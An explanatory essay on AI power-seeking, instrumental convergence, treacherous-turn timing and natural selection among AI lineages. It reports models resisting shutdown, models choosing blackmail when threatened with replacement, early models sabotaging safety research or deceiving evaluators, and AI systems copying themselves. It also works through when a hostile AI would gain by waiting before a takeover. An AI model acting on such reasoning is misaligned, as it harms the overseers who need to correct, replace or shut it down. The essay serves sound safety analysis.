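| Position A gives more power than position B if... | A random agent choosing between them... |
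|---|---|
| A offers every lottery that B offers, and more | is more likely to choose A |
| A extends B's range of lotteries in every direction | chooses A with probability 1 |
| A meets the first condition after some outcomes swap places | is at least as likely to choose A as B |
| A meets the second condition after some outcomes swap places | is more likely to choose A |

Power is a convergent goal in several senses. Survival is one example, because a dead agent has only one lottery (a set of possible outcomes and their probabilities) left, and a living agent could usually get the same one by doing nothing. Free information never narrows the range of lotteries available to an agent, because the agent can ignore it. Money, energy and computing power may widen that range in every direction, and if they do, almost any agent would accept at least a small risk to get them.

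But most real choices also close off some possibilities, so these rankings often don't apply. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all possible positions can always predict which of two positions a random agent is more likely to choose. A version of his proof with four outcomes shows why. In position A, the agent can rule out one outcome, leaving the other three with a 1/3 chance each. In position B, it can raise one outcome's chance to 1/2, leaving the others with 1/6 each.

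Suppose an agent is easy to please, so that three of the four outcomes are worth 1 to it and the fourth is worth 0. It can expect 1 in A, where it can rule out the bad outcome, but only 5/6 in B, so it prefers A. An agent that is hard to please, for which one outcome is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0, can expect 1/3 in A and 1/2 in B, so it prefers B. We can't say which position gives more useful power without knowing which kind of agent is more common.

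The problem mostly disappears if near-absolute power is available. An agent with absolute power could bring about any outcome with certainty, so no position could be better for it, whatever its goal. Near-absolute power is almost as good. Tarsney concludes that it would tempt most agents unless they expected to do very well without it or to lose a lot by seeking it. He thinks instrumental convergence might be of relatively little use for predicting what an AI would do in a world with many strong parties, where nobody could hope for anything close to absolute power.

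The push toward dominance therefore depends on the argument's other premises. An AI is most likely to seek dominance when it has a good chance of achieving it, which depends on its lead over its rivals and how well they can resist. If rivals keep pace, the same AI with the same goal might never try.

### Gallow's objection and the timing problem

Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that something can be useful to have without being rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help most people get what they want, but few try to become one, because it would take a lot of time and they would probably fail.

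Gallow then examines what a superintelligent agent with random desires would do. Its desires are about complete ways the world could turn out, including the choices it makes along the way. He proves that in a one-off choice between two acts, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. For example, there is a 50% chance that it would rather seize the world's computers than carry on as before.

With more than two acts, the agent is somewhat biased towards those with more predictable results. In one of Gallow's examples, the chances for three acts are 38%, 33% and 29%. He also finds biases towards keeping its present desires and towards acts that leave it more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, better technology or more resources, so he thinks random desires give only weak support to the prediction of catastrophe.

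The best reply uses his own finding about later choices. Suppose an agent could follow ten complete plans, each equally likely to be the best. If nine of them begin with acquiring resources, there is a 90% chance that the best plan begins that way. The size of the bias towards acquiring resources therefore depends on what share of the useful plans begin this way. The preference for predictable results could weaken that bias, since an agent may not know what it would do with its new resources.

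Another reply is that real AI systems won't have random desires. Developers train them to get results, and agents that care about results have more use for power than agents with random preferences about their own actions. This is plausible, but if the argument depends on agents caring about results, we can no longer predict power-seeking while knowing nothing about their goals. We would need to know what training actually produces.

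In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), the philosophers Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler challenge goal preservation, an item on Bostrom's list that Gallow accepts. They argue that an agent is instrumentally irrational only if it fails to take the necessary means to a goal it has. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so it has not failed in this way. If they are right, instrumental rationality gives an agent no reason to keep its goals. This would also weaken the survival premise, since an agent that gave up its goals easily might survive for centuries without pursuing any one plan.

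But an agent that foresees a change can act before it happens. Suppose an AI wants paperclips, and its developer is about to give it a different goal. The AI can predict that the change will mean fewer paperclips, and because it still wants paperclips, it has a reason to prevent the change. An agent that ranks futures by its present goal would resist unless the change brought something in return. The timing objection is stronger for changes that the agent doesn't foresee, such as gradual drift as it learns, and for agents that don't rank futures this way.

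### From useful power to catastrophic power-seeking

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, divides the argument into three claims:

1. Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of agents would probably pursue power.
3. They would pursue so much that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

The six-premise argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* depends on something like the third claim, but Thorstad argues that most defences of instrumental convergence establish much less. He says money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Even people who pursue money or influence rarely want to rule the world.

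Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to the general point. They compare AI systems with nation-states, which seek power but don't necessarily destroy all their competitors, partly because they may give some weight to the welfare of people in other countries.

One defense of the third claim is that developers will deploy AI systems with misaligned goals, meaning goals people wouldn't want them to have. Thorstad replies that the degree of misalignment matters. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but not dangerous. For this defense to work, an AI would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or care so much about something else that the gains outweighed the disempowerment.

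Researchers have seen plenty of smaller failures. One agent, rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, learned to put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. Thorstad thinks we can learn little about advanced systems from such examples, because many of these agents were very simple and language models understand human instructions much better. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

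GPT-4o's answer is good evidence that language models can recognise a terrible plan. It is weaker evidence about what an AI would do if it had strong reasons to act badly and the power to succeed, since a person can explain why fraud is wrong and still commit it.

Thorstad also thinks the power-seeking theorem can't establish the third claim. In Turner and colleagues' sense, an AI gains power whenever it becomes better able to achieve its goals, which might be to save whales or help people. Their results about shutdown would help explain why people might fail to stop a dangerous AI, but not why it would try to disempower them.

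He also questions how the theorem counts options. Suppose developers add a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland. An agent that enters can never leave, but it can move freely between the states, which perhaps differ only in how many sheep it counts. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there, so developers could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. This seems absurd, probably because a sensible agent would see all these states as much the same. If so, counting states is also a poor way to predict whether an agent would avoid shutdown.

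This is a serious problem for using the theorem as a forecast, but it weakens the informal argument less. An AI with the goal of curing cancer has the same reason to avoid Dreamland as to avoid shutdown, because it can't cure cancer in either state. That reason comes from the AI's goal, not from the number of available states.

Thorstad's last objection is that reshuffled goals may not be realistic alternatives. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he gives those two outcomes would make him prefer robbery, but that doesn't show he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of outcomes would create many more reshufflings that favour crime without making him any more likely to be a criminal. Similarly, most reshufflings of a well-trained AI's goals might be dangerous even though its training was very unlikely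 to produce the dangerous ones.

This moves the debate to how reliable training is. Tarsney notes that even a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough reason to worry. He also says he hasn't shown that the goals of future AI systems will be anything close to random, and that it is unclear how hard alignment will be. Thorstad argues that nobody has established the third claim, but he doesn't show that it is false.

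### How the answer depends on the goal

A simple calculation shows how much the details of a goal can matter. Suppose an AI system can either cooperate and keep a secure 1% of the world's resources, or try to take everything and get nothing if it fails. It tries whenever doing so has the higher expected value.

| What the AI system cares about | It tries if its chance of success is above |
|---|---|
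| Resources, in proportion to their amount | 1% |
| The same, but success would also do harm that cancels half of what it gains | 2% |
| The square root of its resources, which makes it risk-averse | 10% |
| Resources in proportion, but it values each year 30% less than the one before, and taking over needs ten years | 35% |
| Resources in proportion, but it dislikes trying to take over as much as losing half of everything | 51% |
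| Having at least 1% of all resources | It never tries |

An AI that values resources in proportion to their amount takes enormous risks to gain dominance, because success would give it a hundred times what it has now. A risk-averse AI values each additional unit less than the last, so success is only ten times as good as cooperating. It still seeks dominance if its chance of success is high enough.

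A short goal horizon can matter even more. If the AI discounted the future at 40% a year instead of 30%, it would never try to take over. Gallow gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Improving its own mind or collecting resources would only delay the milk. But the effect of discounting depends on how long the takeover would take. If it took a month, discounting at 30% a year would hardly change the AI's decision.

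Discounting the future doesn't stop expansion either. Bostrom considers an agent that could launch another space probe in 100 million years. Today, the agent gives almost no weight to the probe's benefits or to the resources it would use. When the time comes, the agent compares the two again and may still find the launch worthwhile. Discounting deters the agent when there is a long wait between spending the resources and getting the benefits.

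A satiable goal is one that an agent can fully achieve with limited resources, as in the table's last row. Such a goal seems to remove the reason for seeking dominance only if the agent is sure that it has succeeded and will keep what it has. Bostrom imagines an AI that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using more resources to check its count, for as long as checking had no downside. The risk of losing what it has can also give an agent a reason to seek dominance. If the satiable AI in the table had only an 80% chance of keeping its 1%, it would try to take over whenever its chance of success was above 80%.

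How much other values deter the AI depends on whether they apply to the outcome or to the attempt. In the second row, the AI regrets the harm that its success would do to people, but this barely changes its decision because winning is still worth fifty times as much as cooperating. The harm would have to cancel 99% of the gain to deter the AI completely. In the fifth row, the AI objects to the attempt itself, whether or not it succeeds, and this deters it much more. Thorstad's reluctance to rob a bank may be partly an objection to the attempt itself.

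Tarsney also considers such aversions. He suggests that if we know nothing about an agent's values, it is as likely to be attracted to power-seeking as averse to it, so power could still be convergent overall. But developers can train an AI to dislike seizing power. It might or might not keep that dislike when its circumstances changed.

These decisions are all about whether to try at a given chance of success. An AI that wouldn't try today might try later if its chances improved, so the timing of an attempt raises further problems. A lineage of AIs with limited goals could also expand through selection, which doesn't require a desire for power.

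### What do present models seem to want?

Several experiments have put AI models in situations where an intermediate goal such as survival would help them. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, gave models a simple task on a computer that was due to shut down before they could finish. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the shutdown even when told not to. In some cases they did so up to 97% of the time.

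In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind examined Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in Palisade's experiment and concluded that the model was trying to complete what it took to be its main task. When they told it clearly that allowing the shutdown had priority, it stopped resisting, as did OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. So these models were avoiding shutdown as a means to an end, much as Bostrom would predict from instrumental convergence, but the end was a short task and a clearer instruction was enough to change their behaviour.

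Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) reports more worrying results. The researchers gave 16 models from several companies the role of an email assistant at a fictional firm, then threatened to replace them or gave them a goal that conflicted with the firm's plans. Models from every developer sometimes chose harmful actions such as blackmail, and some did so after acknowledging that the actions were unethical. This weakens Thorstad's argument from GPT-4o's moral answers, because a model that can explain why an action is wrong may still do it. However, the researchers deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement or achieve their goals, so we can't infer from the results how often this would happen in ordinary use.

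An agent with the same willingness to do harm and a goal that lasted for decades would have a much stronger reason to seek dominance. But none of these studies measured how far into the future the models' goals extended.

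## Would such an AI wait or act early?

An AI with goals that extend decades ahead could see a use for control and still wait to seek it. It might do better to behave well until its chances improved. If waiting had no downside, even a very weak AI could become dangerous by lasting long enough.

### The case for patience

In *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, Yampolskiy argues that debates about AI risk focus too much on sudden takeovers. A hostile AI could first build trust and make itself useful in power grids, finance, health care and supply chains. Over years or decades, it would gather resources and influence policy while people came to depend on it and grew less watchful. By the time it acted openly, people could hardly resist. Yampolskiy suggests that an AI that doesn't age might not mind waiting decades.

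This is a slow version of what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns against people once it is strong enough to win. As *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) explains, an AI that revealed hostile goals while people could still modify it or shut it down would undermine those goals. A weak AI's good behaviour is therefore poor evidence of how it would behave if it were strong, because a friendly AI and a patient hostile one would act alike while weak. The turn could come after a week or a century, and in Yampolskiy's version the AI waits long enough for people to lose the ability to manage without it.

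His argument is conceptual and assumes that the AI has no expiry date, that its goals stay the same, and that it keeps getting stronger relative to everyone who might oppose it. The last of these assumptions could fail even if the AI kept improving, because other AI systems would be improving too. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines whether AI models might fake good behaviour during training to gain power later. Carlsmith imagines a second-tier company's model that expects a general AI uprising in a few years. By then, so many systems with different goals might be competing for power that this model would get little or nothing.

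Whether patience is intelligent depends on the situation, though Yampolskiy also notes that people often treat it as a sign of intelligence. For example, a prisoner who is about to be moved to a more secure prison would be foolish to start a tunnel that would take ten years to dig.

### When waiting pays

Let *p(t)* be an AI's chance of success if it tries to take over at time *t*. It faces a yearly rate *r* of being replaced before it can try, and it discounts the future at a yearly rate *d*. If success is worth 1 and failure is worth 0, a plan to try at time *t* is worth

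p(t) × e^(−(r + d)t)

Waiting a little longer increases this value only while

p′(t)/p(t) > r + d

The left side is the percentage rate at which the chance of success is growing. Waiting therefore makes sense only while that rate exceeds the combined rate of replacement and discounting. *Can the AI afford to wait?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a similar trade-off between improving odds and "goal decay", the gradual loss of the AI's present goals.

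The table shows the overall chance of taking over for an AI whose chance of success starts at 1%, doubles every year for six years and then stays at 64%. The overall chance accounts for the risk that the AI is gone before it can try.

| Yearly chance of remaining in place | Try now | Wait 3 years | Wait 6 years | Wait 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 7% | 47% | 38% |
| 80% | 1% | 4% | 17% | 7% |
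| 50% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0.06% |
| 40% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.007% |

At 50%, the doubling offsets the risk, and below that, each year of waiting leaves the AI worse off. Discounting the future also reduces the gain from waiting. With an 80% chance of remaining in place, an AI that values each year 30% less than the one before would still gain slightly by waiting, because 2 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 1.12. At a discount of 40% a year, the product would be 0.96 and the AI would lose by waiting.

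The AI also has to care about the period when an opportunity comes. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a model wants gold coins over the next six months but can't escape for at least a year, so it has no reason to prepare for the escape. Very fast AI progress could bring the opportunity sooner, so the model would need less patience.

A chance of success can't exceed 100%, so its percentage growth must eventually slow. An AI with a 64% chance of success and an 80% chance of lasting another year should wait that year only if doing so would raise its chance of success above 80%. With the same odds of lasting, it has no reason to wait once its chance of success is above 80%. Delaying a year to go from 95% to 99% makes sense only if the risk of replacement is below about 4%. Yampolskiy's AI, which waits until resistance is negligible, would therefore already have to be very unlikely to be replaced.

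### The value of never trying

People might also offer the AI a deal that it values at 20% of a successful takeover, on the condition that it reveal its goals, which would end any hope of taking over. To the AI, this deal is worth more than trying now, at 1%, or waiting six years, at 17%.

The result changes if the AI can get the same benefit by behaving well, keeps it even if it is replaced, and loses it only by trying to take over. Its best plan is then to behave well for six years and attempt a takeover if it is still there. This plan is worth about 32% of a takeover, because the AI has a 26% chance of lasting long enough to make an attempt with a 64% chance of success, and otherwise keeps the 20% benefit. So a peaceful option that easily prevents an attempt today might not prevent one later. To deter the AI in year six, the peaceful option would have to be worth more than 64% of a takeover.

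An AI with an easily satisfied goal usually has less to gain from waiting, but Carlsmith points out an exception. An AI that wants to make at least one paperclip would probably make it now, unless human control prevented it from making any. In that case, it could have a reason to wait for a chance to escape.

A reader's comment on *Can the AI afford to wait?* suggests other peaceful strategies. An AI could trade, ask for legal rights or try to persuade people to share its values. Its writings might continue to influence people after its developers deleted it.

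### How long do models last?

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 about three months after Claude Opus 4.5. Companies often keep older models available for a while after a new release, but if a company withdraws each model a year after release, none can wait six years. In the example, a model's chance of success would reach only 2% by the time it was withdrawn.

Even that 2% may be too high, because a model's chance of success might not rise while it waits. Much of the growth in AI capability comes from new models, and an old model doesn't improve when its developer releases a better one. The old model might gain from better tools, wider access or growing trust, but its developer could also use the newer models to monitor it. Yampolskiy's assumption that strength rises over time therefore fits a series of models better than any single model.

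A model might still wait if it expected later models in its series to pursue its goals. Suppose a new model replaces the old one every three months, and the first model values a takeover by its immediate successor at 90% of a takeover of its own. Each further replacement reduces the value by another 10%. If the chance of success is 1% now and doubles every year, leaving the attempt to a successor six years later is worth about 5% of a certain takeover by the first model, compared with 1% for trying now. If each replacement preserves only 80% of the value, waiting is worth 0.3%, so trying now is better. The two options are equally good when each replacement preserves about 84%. Frequent releases therefore make waiting a bad plan unless successive models have very similar goals.

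Goals can also change while a single model is still in training. Training may change an AI's goal even if the AI tries to protect it by scoring well. Carlsmith compares such an AI to an altruist who agrees to stack bricks for a million years in return for billions of dollars to give away. After every brick, a machine adjusts the altruist's brain to improve the stacking. By the end, the altruist might care more about bricks than about helping anyone.

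An AI that wants paperclips and one that wants staples would both try to score well in training, so neither goal would lower the score. Training would therefore not push the AI to change its goal, which is one reason to think the goal would survive. But training would not correct accidental changes either, so the paperclip goal could turn into the staple goal.

Developers may also abandon a model for reasons unrelated to its behaviour, such as a competitor's success or a change of chief executive. *Can the AI afford to wait?* guesses that this is less likely than a change of goals during training, but the model could do less to prevent being abandoned. The risk would therefore limit how long even an AI with perfectly stable goals could safely wait.

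### What would a model count as survival?

A model might care about its own weights, about the family of models it belongs to, or only about its goals. An AI that just wants paperclips can accept its own deletion if its successor will make as many, but one that wants to make them itself can't. Carlsmith is unsure whether AI systems will develop goals that depend on a sense of personal identity. He notes that developers often run copies of a model on many machines at once, which could affect any sense of identity it acquires.

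*Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) tested how three models treat systems that resemble them to different degrees. Each model played an AI that earns credits by doing tasks and pays 10 credits a round for upkeep. If its balance falls below zero, it shuts down permanently. The model chose between packages of tasks that paid different amounts to it and to another system. In one choice, it had 9 credits and could either earn the 1 credit it needed to keep running or earn nothing and let the other system have 100.

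OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted its own shutdown when this gave 10,000 extra credits to its "continuation", but almost never when they went to a "fork". The two descriptions differed only in that word, and in both, the other system had a copy of everything the model had seen so far. When neither system's survival was at stake, GPT-5.6 Sol valued credits for a continuation, a fork or a system with similar goals as highly as its own.

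Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 cooperated with nearly every type of system and would shut down to keep another one running. It was less protective of a system that spent its spare credits on video games. When told that a model's credits would be averaged over many runs, it began to value credits for its own copies more than those for other systems.

Perrault and Wilder warn that changes in framing can dramatically alter these choices, so the results may not apply elsewhere. The other systems also ran alongside the model, and none was a successor trained later. But if a single word can change whether GPT-5.6 Sol gives up its existence for a copy, we can't assume that a model would treat its replacement as a form of survival.

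### Could an early model rely on later ones?

*Making deals with early schemers*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers AI models that hide bad goals but are too weak to take over. Such models should expect better ones to replace them soon. They could rely on their successors in three ways, but Redwood has doubts about each.

First, later models might have similar goals anyway because developers train them in similar ways. Carlsmith, writing in 2023, imagines a GPT-6 that can't escape and a GPT-8 that can. He expects their goals to be much closer to each other's than to any particular person's, so GPT-6 might plant a weakness in some code for GPT-8 to use. Redwood replies that an AI that cared specifically about itself would gain nothing from this, and that developers could make shared goals less likely by changing the training data between models.

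Second, GPT-8 might reward GPT-6 for its help even if they wanted different things. But GPT-8 might not exist when GPT-6 has to decide, and once GPT-8 had escaped, it could keep everything. Some writers think very capable AIs could cooperate anyway by predicting each other's reasoning. Carlsmith thinks they assume this too readily, at least for AIs that are only somewhat better than people.

Third, an early model could try to shape its successor's goals. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) gives models a test question, based on the scenario *AI 2027*, in which one answer is to align the successor with the model's own values while deceiving the evaluators. Redwood thinks this would be hard. If the developers failed to give the early model the goals they wanted, it is unclear why the model would do better while working in secret and with less feedback. In Carlsmith's example, GPT-6 would have to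 influence GPT-7, which would then have to pass the goal on to GPT-8.

Relying on successors could still be worthwhile even if they aren't certain to help. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being replaced each year and values a takeover by its successor at 60% of its own takeover. Each year of waiting then loses 20% of the value on average, the same as for a model with an 80% chance of remaining in place each year and no useful successors. Waiting six years is again worth about 17%.

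### Acting early or making a deal

A model that can't rely on its successors may have to act soon or not at all. *Can the AI afford to wait?* argues that the first takeover attempt might therefore come from a fairly weak AI, perhaps one still below human level at many mental tasks. People would have a better chance of defeating it. Some readers of the post expect that some AIs will misjudge their chances and try too early, while others will wait too long.

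An early attempt has other disadvantages for the AI. Even if the AI won, it might still need people to run the mines, factories and power plants that Cotra and Lee discuss. A failed attempt would warn people about the AI's successors, so an AI that hoped those successors would share its goals would have a good reason to keep quiet. In a story by Redwood, an early model never tries to take over but quietly sabotages safety research, and its successor takes over later.

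Redwood's alternative is to offer early models a deal. An AI company would donate money to a foundation that represents the AI's interests. In return, the AI would reveal its bad goals, stop its sabotage and report any security flaws it knew about. The foundation would invest most of the money until people could check that the AI had kept the agreement.

In the earlier example, an AI that could neither wait nor rely on successors would gain from any offer it valued at more than 1% of a takeover. If it saw only a 50% chance that people would keep their promise, they would have to offer more than 2%. With the same doubt, an AI that valued waiting at 17% would want more than 34%, and one with a 64% chance of success would refuse even an offer of everything, since that offer would be worth at most 50% to it. So rapid replacement should reduce how much people need to offer, while faith in successors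 should increase it.

Gaining the AI's trust may be difficult. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* points out that people have so much control over what an AI sees and remembers that it can't easily tell a real offer from a test. It also can't sue anyone who breaks a promise, because AI systems are not legal persons. Developers sometimes train models to believe invented facts, and Redwood worries that a model that knows this would be less likely to believe a real offer.

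## Does natural selection favour whatever persists and expands?

An AI that weighs whether to wait or act must have goals and some idea of its chances. Natural selection requires neither, so it might provide the pressure toward control that the persistence argument depends on, even if no agent seeks control.

### What selection requires

In 1970 the geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions: individuals differ, their differences affect how many descendants they leave, and their descendants tend to inherit those differences. None of these conditions requires genes, so selection could also act on languages, companies or software. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the conditions to whole trained models and their lineages. On this view, training a single model is like the development of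 an embryo, and selection happens when developers copy, modify, keep or abandon the finished model.

The Price equation, which George Price published in the early 1970s, gives the size of the effect. Let *z* be any trait, *f* the number of descendants an individual leaves, and *F* the average of *f* across the population. From one generation to the next,

change in average z = Cov(f/F, z) + E(z′ − z)

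The first term is the covariance between the trait and relative reproductive success, which is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more descendants. The second term measures how much the trait changes in transmission. Here *z′* is the average trait among an individual's descendants, and *E* is an average that weights each parent by its number of descendants.

Suppose a population has 20 expansive agents, which leave three copies each, and 80 quiet ones, which leave two. Let *z* be 1 for an expansive agent and 0 for a quiet one. Then *F* is 2.2, and the first term is 0.6/2.2 − 0.2, or about 0.073. If copying is exact, the second term is zero and the expansive share rises from 20% to 27%. But if 30% of the expansive agents' copies are quiet, the second term is about −0.082 and the share falls to 19%.

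| Expansive agents' copies that turn out quiet | Expansive share after one generation | Expansive share in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 100% |
| 20% | 22% | 40% |
| 30% | 19% | 10% |
| 40% | 16% | 0% |

In every row, expansive agents leave 1.5 times as many copies as quiet ones, yet they take over completely only in the first row. An AI lineage that spreads quickly but often loses the traits that made it spread could stay a minority forever.

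### Lasting without reproducing

The persistence argument is about an agent lasting, which is different from leaving descendants. Biologists and philosophers disagree about whether survival alone counts as natural selection. In 2014 the biologist W. Ford Doolittle argued that it does, because traits that help things survive become more common among the survivors even if nothing reproduces. He wanted to explain how the Earth's biosphere might have acquired features that keep it stable. Selection between competing parents can't have produced those features, because there is only one biosphere and it has no offspring.

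The philosopher Frédéric Bouchard defines fitness in terms of persistence and treats reproduction as one way to persist. One of his examples is the quaking aspen, a tree whose root system can send up thousands of genetically identical trunks. A grove that spreads this way becomes harder to kill, even if it produces no separate offspring. Pierrick Bourrat, another philosopher, simulated entities that could neither reproduce nor pass on their traits, and found that selection could still act on differences in how long they lasted. When he let mutations introduce new abilities, reproduction and inheritance evolved.

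Bourrat's result suggests how persistence might lead to expansion, since making copies is a good way to last. But the result depends on new variation, and survival without copying has a much weaker effect. Suppose ten of 1,000 agents can't die, the other 990 each face a 10% chance of dying every year, and none can reproduce. After a century the ten will almost certainly be the only ones left, but their number won't have grown, and they may control no more than they did at the start. If a single newcomer started a lineage that grew by 5% a year, its lineage would outnumber them within 50 years.

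An old AI model on a disk is in the same position as the ten. It may outlast every system built in its decade and still make up a shrinking share of all copies, because people copy newer models more often.

### Hendrycks's argument about AI

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that selection will probably make the most influential AI agents selfish. His first premise is that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens people's efforts to choose safe systems. His second is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. He calls a system selfish if it spreads its own information at others' expense, whether or not it intends to. For example, a male lion that kills another male's cubs leaves more cubs of his own, even if that isn't his aim.

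Hendrycks thinks AI will easily meet Lewontin's conditions. Companies and armies will want different agents for different jobs, which supplies variation. Developers base new systems on old ones or imitate successful rivals, so traits carry over even without exact copying. And people will adopt some systems more widely than others.

He then describes how harmful traits could help a system spread. An agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught breaking it, so the second will sometimes earn more for its owner. Of two otherwise similar systems, people are more likely to shut down the one that is easy to switch off. A system that only appears useful may sell as well as one that is useful. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) adds the case of AIs that help people build successors that are more intelligent but harder to understand, which reduces human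 control without any plan to do so.

Hendrycks thinks speed makes the problem worse, because a human generation takes decades, whereas software could go through many generations in a day. He also expects that people will remove human checks after long periods without errors, since checking costs money. He argues that even if some developers build AI systems that put people first, other developers' systems will outcompete them.

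Animals sometimes help one another, mostly because they are related or expect help in return. Hendrycks doubts that either reason would protect people from much more capable AIs, which would not be our relatives and might have little to gain from us.

The argument is about the traits of a population, and Hendrycks considers many competing AIs more likely than a single AI that suddenly takes control.

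### Would developers be breeding AI or releasing it?

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs meet them too, and breeders have made many dogs gentle and obedient by preventing aggressive ones from breeding. They argue that Hendrycks starts with a definition of selection that covers deliberate breeding, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection in the wild.

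In their view, the important question is who controls reproduction. Today, people decide which AI systems to develop, release and withdraw, so AI is domesticated. Domesticated AI could still be dangerous, since an army might breed it for aggression as some people breed fighting dogs, but somebody would have chosen its traits.

Boudry and Friederich also argue that AI development differs from biological evolution in several ways. Engineers can foresee some of the effects of a change and make big leaps, and they borrow ideas from unrelated systems, so lineages mix. Digital copying can be almost perfect, which leaves selection with few new variants unless designers introduce them. But in the table above, a successful type takes over completely only if its copies are exact.

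Boudry and Friederich consider whether a selfish AI could fool its breeders. They argue that an AI that hides its selfishness is already selfish, so selection can't be what made it selfish. For selection to explain the trait, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last without the developers reacting.

However, selection could favour deception before any system had selfish goals. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AI systems that design their successors while people decide which ones get computing power. If fooling the human evaluators adds to a system's success on top of its real ability, selection favours both ability and deception. Harris suggests rewarding performance on well-defined tasks that a computer can score without human judgement.

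If deceptive systems produced 10% more successors than honest ones, developers would have to find and withdraw about 9% of those successors to stop deception from spreading. If they caught 20%, the number of deceptive systems relative to honest ones would change by a factor of 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88 per generation, so deception would become rarer. If they caught only 5%, the factor would be 1.045 and deception would spread.

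In *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels draw a similar line between breeding and wild evolution, calling the two cases "breeder" and "ecosystem" scenarios. Boudry argued in reply, in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) and in a letter to the journal, that they had overstated how close the ecosystem scenario is.

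*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that even breeders can fail, because they judge a complex AI by its behaviour and may miss rare disasters. A system that fails catastrophically once in 100,000 tasks has a 90% chance of getting through 10,000 tests without a failure. The paper also says that AI systems in experiments have already copied themselves without explicit instructions, in some cases by exploiting security holes. It says that evolution did not produce this ability, but that the ability could allow a change from breeding to wild evolution.

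The two sides largely agree about what would be dangerous but disagree about how near it is. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, he and his co-authors want complete, centralised human control over AI reproduction. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, object that regulators can't enforce this until they have a measurable test of when a system has become able to evolve. A system could be only partly under human control, for instance if people approved its releases but it wrote the code and ran the tests they relied on.

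### What selection did to AI agents in a market

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) tested selection directly. They created populations of 20 agents that all ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 but had differently worded standing instructions. In each of 25 rounds, every agent answered the same difficult arithmetic problem and received 100 units of money. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In another, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote.

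An agent went bankrupt when its balance fell below zero. The researchers then picked one of the five most profitable agents at random, reworded its instructions, and gave them to a new agent that replaced the bankrupt one. The agents couldn't plan to do well in the market, because they never learned the payment rules or whether their answers were right, and they had no memory of earlier rounds.

| | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens used, first round | Tokens used, last round |
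|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for mistakes | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

In the market that charged for tokens, instructions such as "You are a silent calculator" spread because they kept answers short. The model calculates badly when it doesn't write out its working, so selection for short answers also made them less accurate, even though nothing in that market rewarded wrong answers.

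The third row is a control in which the researchers replaced two random agents each round. Accuracy rose there too, perhaps because the rewording tended to add helpful instructions, but the rise wasn't statistically significant. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each version ten times, and both markets ended with accuracy significantly different from the control's. They could not show that selection caused the rise in token use in the first market.

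This experiment is sound evidence that selection can change AI agents in ways nobody intended. It is much weaker evidence for Hendrycks's claim about selfishness, because the successful agents were careful in one market and merely brief in the other. The agents could not trade, communicate or resist replacement, so they had no way to seek power. The experiment also used only one model and one kind of task.

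Pilgrim and colleagues describe a separate experiment in which agents bidding for contracts rewrote their own instructions and learned to misrepresent their abilities. This is closer to what Hendrycks fears, but the agents changed by reflecting on their results, without any selection between agents.

The token market also shows that a lineage's success may do little for its members. On average, 93% of the final agents descended from a single founder, and in eight of the ten runs all of them did. Yet the average agent in the last round used 160 tokens to earn 100 units, so it was still losing money, and the strategy that had spread only made agents go bankrupt more slowly.

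### Must the fittest type take over?

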